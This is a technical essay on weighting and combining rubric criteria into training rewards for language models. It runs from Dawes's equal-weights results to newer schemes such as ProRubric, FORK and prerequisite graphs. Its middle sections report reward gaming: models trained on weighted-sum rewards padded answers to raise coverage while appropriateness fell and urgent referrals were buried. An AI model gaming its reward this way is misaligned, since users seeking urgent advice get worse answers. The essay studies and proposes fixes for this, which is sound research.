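A rubric written for a single prompt usually has no outcome data. Dawes also considers this situation, using the example of an admissions committee that wants to predict a student's success over a whole career. The committee can't measure that success, but it knows that ability and past accomplishment help. It can standardize its measures, putting them on scales with the same spread, and add them up.

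Dawes explained these results by arguing that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the skill is in choosing the right variables, and that simply adding them is then enough.

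### Why the weights matter so little

Suppose a rubric has $K$ criteria that are uncorrelated and have the same variance, $\sigma^2$. The covariance between the weighted sum $\sum w_k g_k$ and the plain sum $\sum g_k$ is $\sigma^2\sum w_k$, because only matching terms contribute. The variances of the two sums are $\sigma^2\sum w_k^2$ and $K\sigma^2$. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation:

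$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k}{\sqrt{K\sum_k w_k^2}}$$

The five positive weights in the infant rubric are 10, 4, 3, 3 and 3, which add up to 23 and whose squares add up to 143. If each piece of advice appears independently in half of all answers, the correlation between scores with equal weights and scores with the written weights is 23/√(5 × 143), or about 0.86. The two sets of weights put two randomly chosen answers in opposite orders only about 6% of the time, but equal weights leave about a quarter of pairs tied.

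Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, writes the same result as $r^2 = 1/(1+v^2)$, where $v$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. This form makes it easier to see when equal weights are a poor approximation. For the written weights, $v^2$ is 0.35. It is 1.67 for the pediatrician's swing weights in the previous section, where the referral is worth more than six times as much as the next piece of advice, and the correlation with equal weights drops to 0.61.

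Criteria are rarely uncorrelated. If every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, the formula becomes

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\sqrt{1+(K-1)\rho}}{\sqrt{K\left[(1-\rho)\sum_k w_k^2+\rho\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2\right]}}$$

For the written weights, $r$ rises from 0.86 to 0.95 when $\rho$ is 0.3. It falls to 0.78 when $\rho$ is −0.1 and to 0.57 when $\rho$ is −0.2. When criteria are positively correlated, good answers meet most of them and bad answers meet few, so any positive weights will separate the two. Weights matter when choosing between answers that are good in different ways, and such choices are common when criteria are negatively correlated.

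Einhorn and Robin Hogarth worked out the worst case in 1975, in which a single criterion deserves all the weight. The squared correlation is then $[1+(K-1)\rho]/K$. With five criteria, $r$ is 0.45 if they are uncorrelated and 0.66 if $\rho$ is 0.3. In more typical cases, equal weights are safer with long lists. Rozeboom calculates that for 20 items with an average correlation of about 0.2 and a $v^2$ below 0.5, the expected squared correlation is over 0.92. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) makes the same point using Samuel Wilks's theorem that, under common conditions, almost all weighted composites of a set of variables rank cases similarly.

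*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) makes the boldest case for equal weights. Its equal-weights theorem concerns $k$ standardized, uncorrelated predictors whose true weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. According to the theorem, using 0.5 for every weight gives an expected loss of less than $k/96$ of the outcome's variance. However, the proof omits a factor of two. Each weight is off by between −0.25 and +0.25, and the average squared error over that range is 0.25²/3, or 1/48, so the expected loss is $k/48$. *A Measurement Model Approach to the Construction of Simple Linear Composite Measures* (Connolly, 1979) credits the correction to Laughlin (1978) and reports that Wainer stood by the conclusion.

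Rozeboom found the more awkward problem that the theorem covers at most three predictors. When predictors are uncorrelated, their squared weights add up to the share of variance explained, which can't exceed 1. Weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75 have an average square above 0.25, so four of them would explain more than 100% of the variance. With three predictors, the loss is at most 6.25% of the variance. That is still small, but this result doesn't justify ignoring weights in general, such as on a rubric with 11 criteria.

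### Where equal weights fail

Every criterion must have the correct sign. Reversing the sign of one of five equally weighted, uncorrelated criteria lowers the total's correlation with the correct sum to 0.60, a larger loss than ignoring all the differences between the written weights would cause. This mistake is easy to make with pitfall criteria, because their correct sign depends on their wording. Each objective must also appear only once, since listing it twice doubles its weight.

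Criteria with equal written weights can still have different effective weights. A yes-or-no criterion that half of all answers meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, but one that 95% meet has a standard deviation of 0.22, so it separates the answers much less. Dawes and Corrigan avoided this problem by standardizing their variables, but rubric scores usually aren't standardized.

The most serious failures occur when one criterion is decisive. With equal weights on the five pieces of advice, Answer A, which gives only the referral, scores 1/5, and Answer B, which gives everything else, scores 4/5. B's lead is far wider than under the written weights. In all of the reversals, which made up 6% of random pairs, equal weights rank the answer without the referral higher. These are the errors that could kill the baby, but a correlation of 0.86 counts them no more heavily than a mix-up between fluids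 and comfort.

High correlations between criteria can also be misleading. Connolly points out that measures may agree because they share an irrelevant influence. Two measures that correlate at 0.71 could each track the thing of interest well, with a validity of 0.84, or both could have no validity. Answer length could be such an influence, since long answers tend to meet more criteria. If that is why the criteria correlate, different weights will produce scores that agree closely, partly because they all reward length.

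### Predicting cases and producing answers

Dawes's evidence comes from cases that do not react to the score. The college grades Dawes added up were already on file, and the 90 students in the Illinois study did not change their behavior to suit a formula. Training, however, changes a policy's answers in response to the score. If two scoring rules agree on most of the policy's early answers but disagree on a few, training under one rule makes the answers it favors more common, including those the other rule would mark down. A correlation between the two rules measured before training may therefore not hold afterward.

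McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, made a related argument about choosing between fixed options. Someone who wants the single best option can ignore any that another option beats on every attribute. Among those that remain, an option that is better on one attribute tends to be worse on another. McClelland therefore argues that attributes are negatively correlated among serious candidates in almost every real decision, even if they are positively correlated in the whole population.

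Dawes and McClelland draw different lessons from the same case. In 1974, the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would stop attackers more reliably, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman had ballistics experts rate bullets on each concern. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. The city adopted a bullet that had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to cause serious injury, and Dawes presents this as a success for simply adding the ratings. McClelland observes that stopping power and avoidance of injury correlated at −0.98, and that only three of the 80 bullets could have ranked first under any weighted sum of the two. If stopping power had deserved a weight of 0.7, the bullet that ranks first under equal weights would have had only 65% of the value of the best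 one.

The infant rubric shows the same effect in training. Under equal weights, the four rollouts from the first section score 1 (A), 4 (B), 2 (temperature and fluids) and 2 (fluids and comfort). A's advantage falls from +0.37 under the written weights to −1.15, the lowest in the group. GRPO would therefore make A less likely, even though it is the only answer with the referral. The equal and written scores correlate at only 0.59 across these four answers, because the only answer with the referral lacks everything else.

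This objection is weaker when the policy can write an answer that meets every good criterion and avoids every fault, because that answer gets the top score under any weights with the right signs. Equal and unequal weights then have the same optimum, and the choice between them affects only how the policy reaches it. The weights matter more when the policy can't satisfy every criterion at once, for example because of a length limit.

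Low correlations can also make poorly chosen weights seem more harmful than they are. McClelland considers two goods that trade off along a quarter circle, with true weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Equal weights explain only 12% of the variation in the options' true values, yet the option they rank highest still has 90% of the maximum value. Swapping the two weights reduces this to 60%, while any weight between 0.1 and 0.4 for the lesser good gives at least 95%. For this kind of choice, putting the weights in the right order matters much more than getting their exact values right.

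### Coarse labels

Labels such as essential, important and optional are a compromise between equal weights and precise ones. The expert only has to choose a class for each criterion, not decide whether fluids deserve 3 points or 4. Rozeboom, though critical of equal weights, calls second-digit precision "generally a waste of effort". If the items are fairly numerous and at least modestly correlated, rounding their weights to a handful of whole numbers almost never changes the composite noticeably.

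Rounding can hurt predictions, however, when it turns small weights into zero. In the late 1970s, Pijl and Nijsse used test scores and other data to predict what type of secondary school Dutch schoolchildren would reach (*Een empirisch onderzoek naar de bruikbaarheid van vereenvoudigde gewichten in multipele regressieanalyses*). Rounding the regression weights to two decimals made the predictions almost no worse. Rounding to one decimal often made them too much worse, because weights just under 0.05 became zero and those predictors dropped out of the equation. Even the lowest label in a rubric should therefore carry some points.

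The number of points each label carries also matters. The next table leaves out aspirin, which neither answer recommends, and gives each answer's share of the remaining points. The referral is labeled essential, temperature important, and the rest optional. The last column shows how closely each set of weights tracks the pediatrician's swing weights if the criteria are uncorrelated. The rank weights give 5 points to the top criterion, 4 to the next, and so on. McClelland suggests this scheme may be accurate enough for most decisions.

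| Weights | Answer A | Answer B | Correlation with swing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Ranks: 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Labels: 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Written points | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Labels: 8, 2, 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Swing weights | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Three labels reproduce the swing weights almost perfectly if an essential criterion weighs 8 times as much as an optional one. With the values that Gunjal and colleagues used, it weighs only 3.3 times as much, and the wrong answer gets the highest score. Rank-based weights also fail, although they put every criterion in the right order. They did better in McClelland's example from the Automobile Club of Southern California, which had weighted 11 features of 24 cars. Rank-based weights picked the car that was best by the club's own weights, while equal weights picked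 one that scored 13% lower.

Coarse labels thus save most of the elicitation work, but the expert must still decide how many optional points an essential criterion is worth. That number also depends on the length of the list. At 8 points, the referral outweighs temperature and the three optional items combined in the infant rubric. If the author adds four more optional items, an answer that includes all the minor advice but omits the referral scores 9 points and again beats one that gives only the referral.

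## The case against adding criteria up

Both careful elicitation and coarse labels still add up the scores for each criterion, so enough minor advice can outweigh an urgent referral. Some researchers conclude that adding the scores is itself the mistake, and that certain criteria should earn credit only when an answer also meets others.

### Rules that limit trade-offs

Decision theorists call a rule compensatory if strength on some criteria can make up for weakness on others. Peter Fishburn's *Noncompensatory Preferences* (1976) formally defines the opposite case as one where a person's choice between two options depends only on which attributes favor each one, not on how large the differences are. A yes-or-no criterion allows only one size of difference, so even a weighted sum of such criteria satisfies this definition. For rubrics, the useful definition is stricter. A rule is non-compensatory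 if no combination of lesser criteria can make up for missing a crucial one.

A conjunctive rule accepts an option only if it meets every requirement, as when an employer interviews only applicants who have both a degree and a license. Such a rule enforces every requirement, but it can't rank the options that fail. Answers A and B both miss something on the infant rubric, so requiring all six criteria would give them both 0. The rule is also sensitive to grading errors. If a judge marks each of 11 criteria correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, a perfect answer passes only 31% of the time.

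A veto cancels an option's other credit because of one specified failure. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to behave safely, averages criteria within each dimension of behavior, but gives the whole dimension a penalty score if the agent violates a "non-negotiable" criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a veto to train models that answer questions about images. It multiplies the weighted sum by 0 if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. The resulting models beat models trained on a plain answer-checking reward by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 benchmarks. But Yu and colleagues changed several things at once, and their main experiments don't isolate the veto's effect. With a veto, one error by the judge can erase a good answer's credit. Vetoed answers also all score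 equally badly, so training can't favor the ones that came close.

A lexicographic rule ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. It compares options on the most important criterion and looks at the next one only if they tie. A beats B because only A contains the referral, and no lower criterion can change that. The drawback is that lower criteria often have no influence. If the top criterion has many levels, even a trivial lead on it decides the ranking.

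When all the criteria are yes-or-no, a weighted sum can reproduce the ranking of a lexicographic rule. Weights of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 would work for the infant rubric, since each weight exceeds the total of those below it. *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* derives the exact conditions under which this is possible, and finds that two-thirds of participants choosing between personal computers used some kind of lexicographic rule. Extreme weights can therefore prevent lower criteria from compensating for a higher one, although on a rubric with 11 criteria the top weight would have to be 1,024 times the bottom one.

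No weights, however extreme, can make the value of one criterion depend on another, as the value of comfort advice depends on the referral.

### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, tests whether models learn to exploit compensation. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical prompts from RubricHub, a collection of rubrics written by language models. Each rubric had about 20 to 30 criteria, and the reward was the usual weighted sum. They then measured the trained model's coverage, which was its score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, and its appropriateness, which was its score on HealthBench's consensus criteria. These consensus criteria were not used in training and include, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

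Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and saved the model at intervals, appropriateness had dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 after only 50 of the 300 training steps.

The 4B model's answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt. One criterion was that the emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent from seeking care. In another conversation, the advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

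The size of the fall depends heavily on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the figures above, recorded a loss of 28.1 points, while a judge from the same family as the one used in training recorded a loss of 8.2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians almost as well as physicians agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on HealthBench's measure). Both judges found that appropriateness fell. Without a rubric, judges from two model families also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, a reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues had reported earlier.

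*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that a weighted sum gives the same reward for meeting a criterion however hard it is to meet. If $p_i$ is the probability that the policy meets criterion $i$, a small increase in $p_i$ raises the expected reward in proportion to the criterion's weight $w_i$ alone. Deciding correctly that a patient needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while reminding the patient to drink fluids takes almost none. If the two criteria have equal weights, the reminder is the easier way to increase the reward.

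Before training, the researchers tested this incentive by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical prompts and measuring how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it added 7.3 points, and adding correct material that no criterion asked for added 22.7. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test added 0.3, and deleting the most important piece of advice subtracted 0.9. Neither effect was larger than that of a harmless paraphrase, which added 1.1. A model could therefore omit the key advice, mention a relevant item without analyzing it, and still receive a higher reward.

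### Grouping criteria

The paper's alternative, called ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that correspond to stages of a consultation. Let $q_i$ be 1 if an answer complies with criterion $i$, by including a good point or avoiding a fault, and 0 otherwise. If $W_k$ is the total weight of the criteria in group $k$, ignoring signs, the reward for $m$ groups is

$$R_3 = \frac{W_1 c_1 + W_2 c_2 + \dots + W_m c_m}{W_1 + W_2 + \dots + W_m}$$

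Here $c_k$ is the product of the $q_i$ in group $k$, so it is 1 only if the answer complies with every criterion in the group. In that case the answer earns the combined weight of the group's criteria, and otherwise it earns nothing for that group. This is a conjunctive rule within each group and a weighted sum across groups.

The infant rubric could have one group for disposition, meaning where the baby should be treated and what the parent must not do, and another for home care. The disposition group contains urgent referral and avoiding aspirin, worth 10 + 8 = 18 points. The home care group contains temperature, fluids, comfort and follow-up, worth 13. Answer A completes the first group and scores 18/31, or 0.58, the same as before. Answer B completes only the second, so it loses the 8 points it used to get for not recommending aspirin. Its score drops from 21/31 to 13/31, or 0.42, which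 is now lower than A's.

The effect on training is larger. In the earlier group of four rollouts, one of the other two contained temperature and fluids, and the other contained fluids and comfort. Neither completes a group of criteria, so both now score 0. A's GRPO advantage rises from +0.37 to +1.29, and B's falls from +1.46 to +0.66.

If the policy meets the criteria independently of one another, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to $p_i$, for a criterion $i$ in group $k$, is

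$$\frac{W_k}{W_1 + \dots + W_m}\,\prod_{j\neq i} p_j$$

The product covers only the other criteria in group $k$, so improving on a criterion is worth more when the policy is already likely to meet the rest of its group. Suppose the policy avoids aspirin 99% of the time and includes each piece of home-care advice half the time. Improving on the referral is worth 18/31 × 0.99, or 0.57, per unit of probability, while improving on fluids is worth 13/31 × 0.5³, or 0.05. The referral is therefore worth 11 times as much as fluids, compared with 3.3 times under the weighted sum.

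But the balance shifts as the policy learns. Once the policy includes each piece of home-care advice 90% of the time, improving on fluids is worth 13/31 × 0.9³, or 0.31, and the referral is worth only 1.9 times as much. Grouping penalizes scattered pieces of advice, but it also strongly rewards completing a nearly finished group, even if the group is unimportant.

Grouping can only enforce what the criteria mention. ProRubric therefore ends each group's description with a failure clause, which states what would make an answer fail that group regardless of its other content. For a training prompt from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric condenses 32 criteria into four groups. The emergency group fails if the answer doesn't recommend urgent evaluation, doesn't tell the person to avoid food and drink, or makes the situation sound non-urgent. The judge reads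 this description as a paragraph and gives a single verdict for the group, so no program multiplies the separate marks.

In the same rubric, points from other groups can still compensate for failing the emergency group. The emergency group has 59 of the 233 points, while the group on possible causes has 118 because so many of the original criteria concerned causes. An answer that fails the emergency group but completes the other three scores 174/233, or 75%.

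In the editing test, grouping the original criteria without rewriting them turned the 7.3-point gain for naming an item into a loss of 0.3. With the full method, naming an item raised the score by 2.2 points, but the needless test lowered it by 5.8. Deleting the most important advice still lowered it by only 2.2, perhaps because many of the untrained model's answers already failed the relevant group.

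### Is the addition to blame?

After training, ProRubric scored 36.8 on appropriateness, compared with 26.0 for the weighted sum, and also had higher coverage. To find the cause, the researchers trained further versions of the 4B model, changing the aggregation in only some of them. All scores below for trained models are averages over three runs. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far the policy has moved from its reference copy.

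| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| **Weighted sum** | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| with a strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| with one criterion for appropriateness added | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| **Original criteria in groups** | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| **One overall rating from the original criteria** | 36.7 | 34.9 |
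| **ProRubric** | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| with a moderate KL penalty | 48.0 | 30.5 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Since the criteria and the training method stayed the same, this is good evidence that the weighted sum caused part of the loss. It is weaker evidence for requiring criteria to be met together, because giving partial credit for each group worked about as well, as did a single overall rating (the implicit aggregation of *Rubrics as Rewards*). None of the successful versions scores each criterion alone and adds up the results.

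The reweighting run is the most direct test of the claim that no weights would have helped. The researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria, which made up 13.5% of all criteria, set formatting and duplicate criteria to 0, and set criteria that called for needless tests to −1. Appropriateness was 25.3, compared with 26.0 without these changes, a difference well within the variation between runs. But tripling may have been too small an increase. If the critical criteria started with average weights, they ended up with about 38% of the positive points, so an answer could still earn most of the reward without meeting them. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the critical criteria outweighed all the others combined.

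Length alone explains little of the loss. Halving the limit made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose by only about a point. The shorter answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's average, so the run doesn't rule out a benefit from much shorter answers. In a separate test, the researchers capped both policies at 2,048 tokens, and a judge with no rubric preferred ProRubric's answers in 83% of the medical comparisons it could decide.

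A strong KL penalty restored most of the weighted sum's appropriateness, but mainly by preventing the model from learning much. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric achieved about the same appropriateness and two more points of coverage, while the weighted sum scored only 27.9 on appropriateness, 20 points lower than ProRubric.

One run suggests that a weighted sum does much less harm when a heavily weighted criterion covers what the others leave out. The researchers added a criterion for whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. They gave it the average weight of a ProRubric group, far more than a typical criterion has. Appropriateness rose to 34.2, almost as high as with grouping, though the reward was still a weighted sum. The test was generous because the new criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. Adding it to ProRubric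 also raised ProRubric's score, to 43.1.

ProRubric without a KL penalty remains 17 points below the untrained model. The model still earns more reward for adding material that completes another group of criteria, and its answers average 9,800 characters after training. The researchers got better results from simple imitation. They fine-tuned the same model on RubricHub's released answers, each chosen as the best of six by rubric score, and appropriateness rose to 66.3 with coverage about equal to ProRubric's. Rubric scores were evidently safe for choosing among a few existing answers, even though training directly on a weighted sum made the model worse. Outside medicine, however, the 8B model trained by imitation lost 12 points on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, while ProRubric gained 7.

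Results differed in other subjects. The researchers trained a separate policy for each of four domains and scored the answers on four general criteria, such as whether the answer dealt with the main request first and avoided repetition. Training on a weighted sum lowered this score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

In dialogue, changing only the aggregation recovered most of the loss. In science, grouping the original criteria or rating them as a whole recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. Science criteria often require a derivation, such as finding a threshold energy from conservation of energy and momentum, so just naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. Judges may also struggle to check several derivations for one verdict. Compensation can be harmless when breadth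 is the goal. On ResearchQA, which tests how thoroughly an answer surveys the scientific literature, the weighted sum beat ProRubric by 62.9 to 61.1.

### Making padding costly

A weighted sum mostly measures recall, the share of the desired content that an answer includes. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FORK, a reward that combines recall with precision, the share of the answer's content that deserves to be there.

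Precision, $P$, is the share of sentences in an answer that are both necessary and factually correct. A language model first splits the answer into units of about one sentence, leaving out greetings and headings. For each criterion that the answer meets, a grader identifies the sentences that contribute and divides one credit equally among them. A sentence can receive credit from several criteria. The grader then sets a credit threshold for the answer, and any sentence with enough credit counts as necessary. The grader also checks whether each sentence is factually correct.

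Sharing the credit discourages repetition. If four sentences repeat the advice to take the baby's temperature, each gets a quarter of the credit. With a threshold of a half, none of the four counts as necessary unless it also contributes to something else.

The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall, $R$:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

When $\beta$ is 1, precision and recall count equally, and larger values give recall more weight. Suppose one answer covers 60% of the rubric and 10 of its 12 sentences are necessary and correct, while another covers 70% but only 10 of its 40 sentences are. The weighted sum is higher for the second answer, 0.70 to 0.60. With $\beta$ at 1, the FORK score is higher for the first, 0.70 to 0.37. The harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low, so high coverage cannot fully make up for padding.

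Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on RubricHub's medical prompts and had GPT-5.4 grade the answers. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4, without seeing a rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Weighted coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
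| with heavier absence-based criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| with two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| with new criteria at every step | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Overall preference, no sum | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Absence-based criteria reward an answer for avoiding something, such as an unsupported claim. For the second trained version, a language model raised the weights of these criteria without changing the rest of the reward. The win rate rose from 3.1% to 8.5%, but precision fell slightly, and on HealthBench prompts the win rate fell from 7.1% to 6.3%. Like the reweighting run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this result suggests that modest changes to the weights can't repair a rubric that mostly rewards answers for what they include. Adding two criteria to the sum, one for necessity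 and one for factual correctness, also helped little.

FORK won 74.1% of comparisons on HealthBench. With $\beta$ at 1.25, its coverage was about the same as the ordinary reward's (35.8 versus 35.7), and its precision was nearly twice as high. On science prompts, the win rate rose from 38.6% with ordinary coverage to 61.5% with FORK. ResearchQA's own score again rewarded breadth, and coverage there fell from 64.4 to 58.9, but GPT-5.4 preferred FORK's answers to the untrained model's 67.1% of the time.

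The choice of mean also mattered. When Ryu and colleagues replaced the harmonic mean of precision and recall with a simple average, precision rose from 53.2 to 55.3 but coverage fell from 32.5 to 26.2. The average had the same weakness, since it let the policy make up for lost coverage with precision.

The win rates deserve some caution because they can evidently depend as much on the instructions to the judge as on the answers. One variant of FORK, which used precision criteria written before training, won 20.7% of comparisons with the main judging prompt and 88.6% with another. FORK itself did well with both prompts. Using a judge's overall preference directly as the reward came close to FORK without any formula for combining criteria, though its coverage was lower.

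FORK doesn't solve the problem of the missing referral, because precision penalizes an answer for what it adds, and answer B's fault is that it leaves the referral out. If every sentence in the two answers about the baby is necessary and correct, both have a precision of 1. A then covers 10 of the 23 positive points and scores 0.61, while B covers 13 and scores 0.72.

### Prerequisites between criteria

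Graphs of prerequisites deal with omissions more selectively. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, have a language model mark which criteria depend on which others. If an answer misses a prerequisite, the criteria that depend on it keep only a fraction $\lambda$ of their credit. The fraction is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 if the dependent criterion applies only when the first one holds, such as a penalty for omitting a caveat that is relevant only if the answer gives medical advice. With $p_i$ as the judge's score for criterion $i$, the adjusted score is

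$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \left(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

where $j$ runs over the prerequisites of $i$. The reward is then a weighted sum of the adjusted scores. If the referral is a strong prerequisite for all the home-care advice, B keeps 2.6 of its 13 points and loses to A by 0.11 to 0.43.

Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.6 after training on medical, legal and writing tasks with this method, called GEAR, compared with 66.4 after training with a plain sum. GEAR also did better than the plain sum on HealthBench's official score, which is surprising because that score is itself a weighted sum. But much of the benefit came from clearer criteria. When Lv and colleagues wrote the prerequisites into the text of the criteria and still added up the marks, the average across two policies rose from 66.5 to 70.2, over half of the way to GEAR's 73.3.

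### Sparse rewards, harder judging and arbitrary groups

Combining criteria into fewer items leaves fewer possible scores. With two groups of criteria, the infant rubric can produce only 0, 13, 18 or 31 points. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes that even counting yes-or-no marks creates many ties, and in GRPO a group of rollouts with identical scores gives the policy no learning signal. When ProRubric put all the criteria in one group, 63% to 66% of the sampled rollout groups had identical rewards, so much of the sampling was wasted. The policy still learned, reaching the same appropriateness as with several groups of criteria, but its coverage was 1.5 points lower.

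*AdvancedIF* (2025) tested an all-or-nothing reward on prompts with complicated instructions. An answer from Llama 4 Maverick earned 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. The trained model fully satisfied 58.1% of the test rubrics on average, compared with 53.6% after training on the fraction of criteria met and 51.4% before training. A very sparse reward can therefore work, but the test was also scored all-or-nothing, which favored that reward. The fractional reward did better on conversations where the model had to follow instructions from earlier turns, by 64.4% to 56.4%. The paper reports an average of 55.7% for an equal mix of the two rewards, but the three scores it gives for that mix average 52.8%, so at least one figure is wrong.

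Harder judging is a more serious problem for strict rules. Lv and colleagues also tried a version that removed all credit from a criterion whenever the judge marked a prerequisite as missing. It averaged 64.0, worse than the plain sum. When people had confirmed that the prerequisites were met, the strict version kept only 23% of the credit it should have kept, while GEAR kept 65%. FORK requires even harder judgments from its grader. When Ryu and colleagues compared their training grader with a panel of stronger models, the correlation was 0.70 on factual correctness but only 0.53 on necessity, so they used shared credits instead of asking directly about necessity. Removing the 40% of sentences with the least credit from 40 sample answers barely reduced coverage, so the credits seem to identify padding.

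The choice of groups can also decide the result. Avoiding aspirin could reasonably be grouped with home care, since it concerns what the parent gives the baby at home. The referral would then stand alone with 10 points, and home care would have 21. B would complete the larger group and win by 21/31 to 10/31, which reverses the order under the same formula.

Some structures work better than others. When Lv and colleagues rewired their graph at random, the HealthBench score fell from 62.9 to 55.8, slightly below the plain sum's 56.7. Two people checked 180 of the original graph's links and judged 91.7% of them valid, but they did not look for links that the model had missed. When a different language model formed ProRubric's groups, appropriateness fell from 39.8 to 38.1 in a single run. That suggests some stability, but no run shuffled criteria between groups to test how much the particular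 grouping mattered. In both studies, language models rather than experts decided which criteria belonged together.

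## The case for changing rewards as the model learns

Careful weights, coarse labels and grouped criteria all produce a fixed formula, which scores the last answer in training the same way as the first. Supporters of the fourth view think a fixed formula trains a model poorly even when it describes a good answer perfectly. An expert's weight reflects how much a criterion should matter in the finished answer. But how much the policy can learn from that criterion also depends on how often the policy already meets it, which changes during training.

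### What a weight does in training

GRPO learns only from differences between rollouts, so a criterion's influence depends on how much it makes the scores vary. If the policy meets criterion $k$ with probability $p_k$, the variance of the mark is $p_k(1-p_k)$. Multiplying the mark by the weight $w_k$ multiplies its variance by $w_k^2$. If the policy meets the criteria independently of one another, the variances add up:

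$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_k w_k g_k\right) = \sum_k w_k^2\, p_k(1-p_k)$$

A criterion's effective weight is its term divided by the sum. Suppose the policy now always gives the urgent referral for the feverish baby, includes temperature and fluids half the time, and includes comfort and follow-up 90% of the time.

| Criterion | Written points | Pass rate | Variance added | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
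| Urgent referral | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0% |
| Temperature | 4 | 0.5 | 4.00 | 51% |
| Fluids | 3 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 29% |
| Comfort | 3 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 10% |
| Follow-up | 3 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 10% |

The referral accounts for 43% of the positive points, but the policy learns nothing from it. This does no harm while the policy keeps giving the referral, and the formula partly corrects the policy if it starts to leave the referral out. At a pass rate of 0.9, the referral would add 100 × 0.09 = 9 to the variance, more than everything else combined.

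A pass rate of zero is more worrying. The referral then also has no effective weight, so the policy won't learn to include it, however many points it is worth. Even if the policy gives the referral in 5% of its answers, a group of eight rollouts contains no referral about two-thirds of the time.

When criteria are correlated, the effective weight is the covariance between a criterion's points and the total score, divided by the variance of the total:

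$$\varepsilon_k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(w_k g_k,\ \sum_j w_j g_j\right)}{\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_j w_j g_j\right)}$$

In the first section's group of four rollouts, which scored 10, 13, 7 and 6 points, this gives the referral an effective weight of 33% and follow-up 40%, although follow-up is worth only 3 points. Fluids get −10% because A, the only answer without advice on fluids, scores above average due to its referral. This update therefore slightly discourages advice that the expert wanted to reward.

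### The same problem in country and university rankings

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, trace this definition to psychometric work by Stanley and Wang in 1968. They study composite indices, which rank countries or universities by a weighted average of indicators. Their example is a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the variance of publications is 7 and that of the others is 1, publications account for 78% of the variance in the total and the others for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for the others, which contradicts its own formula.)

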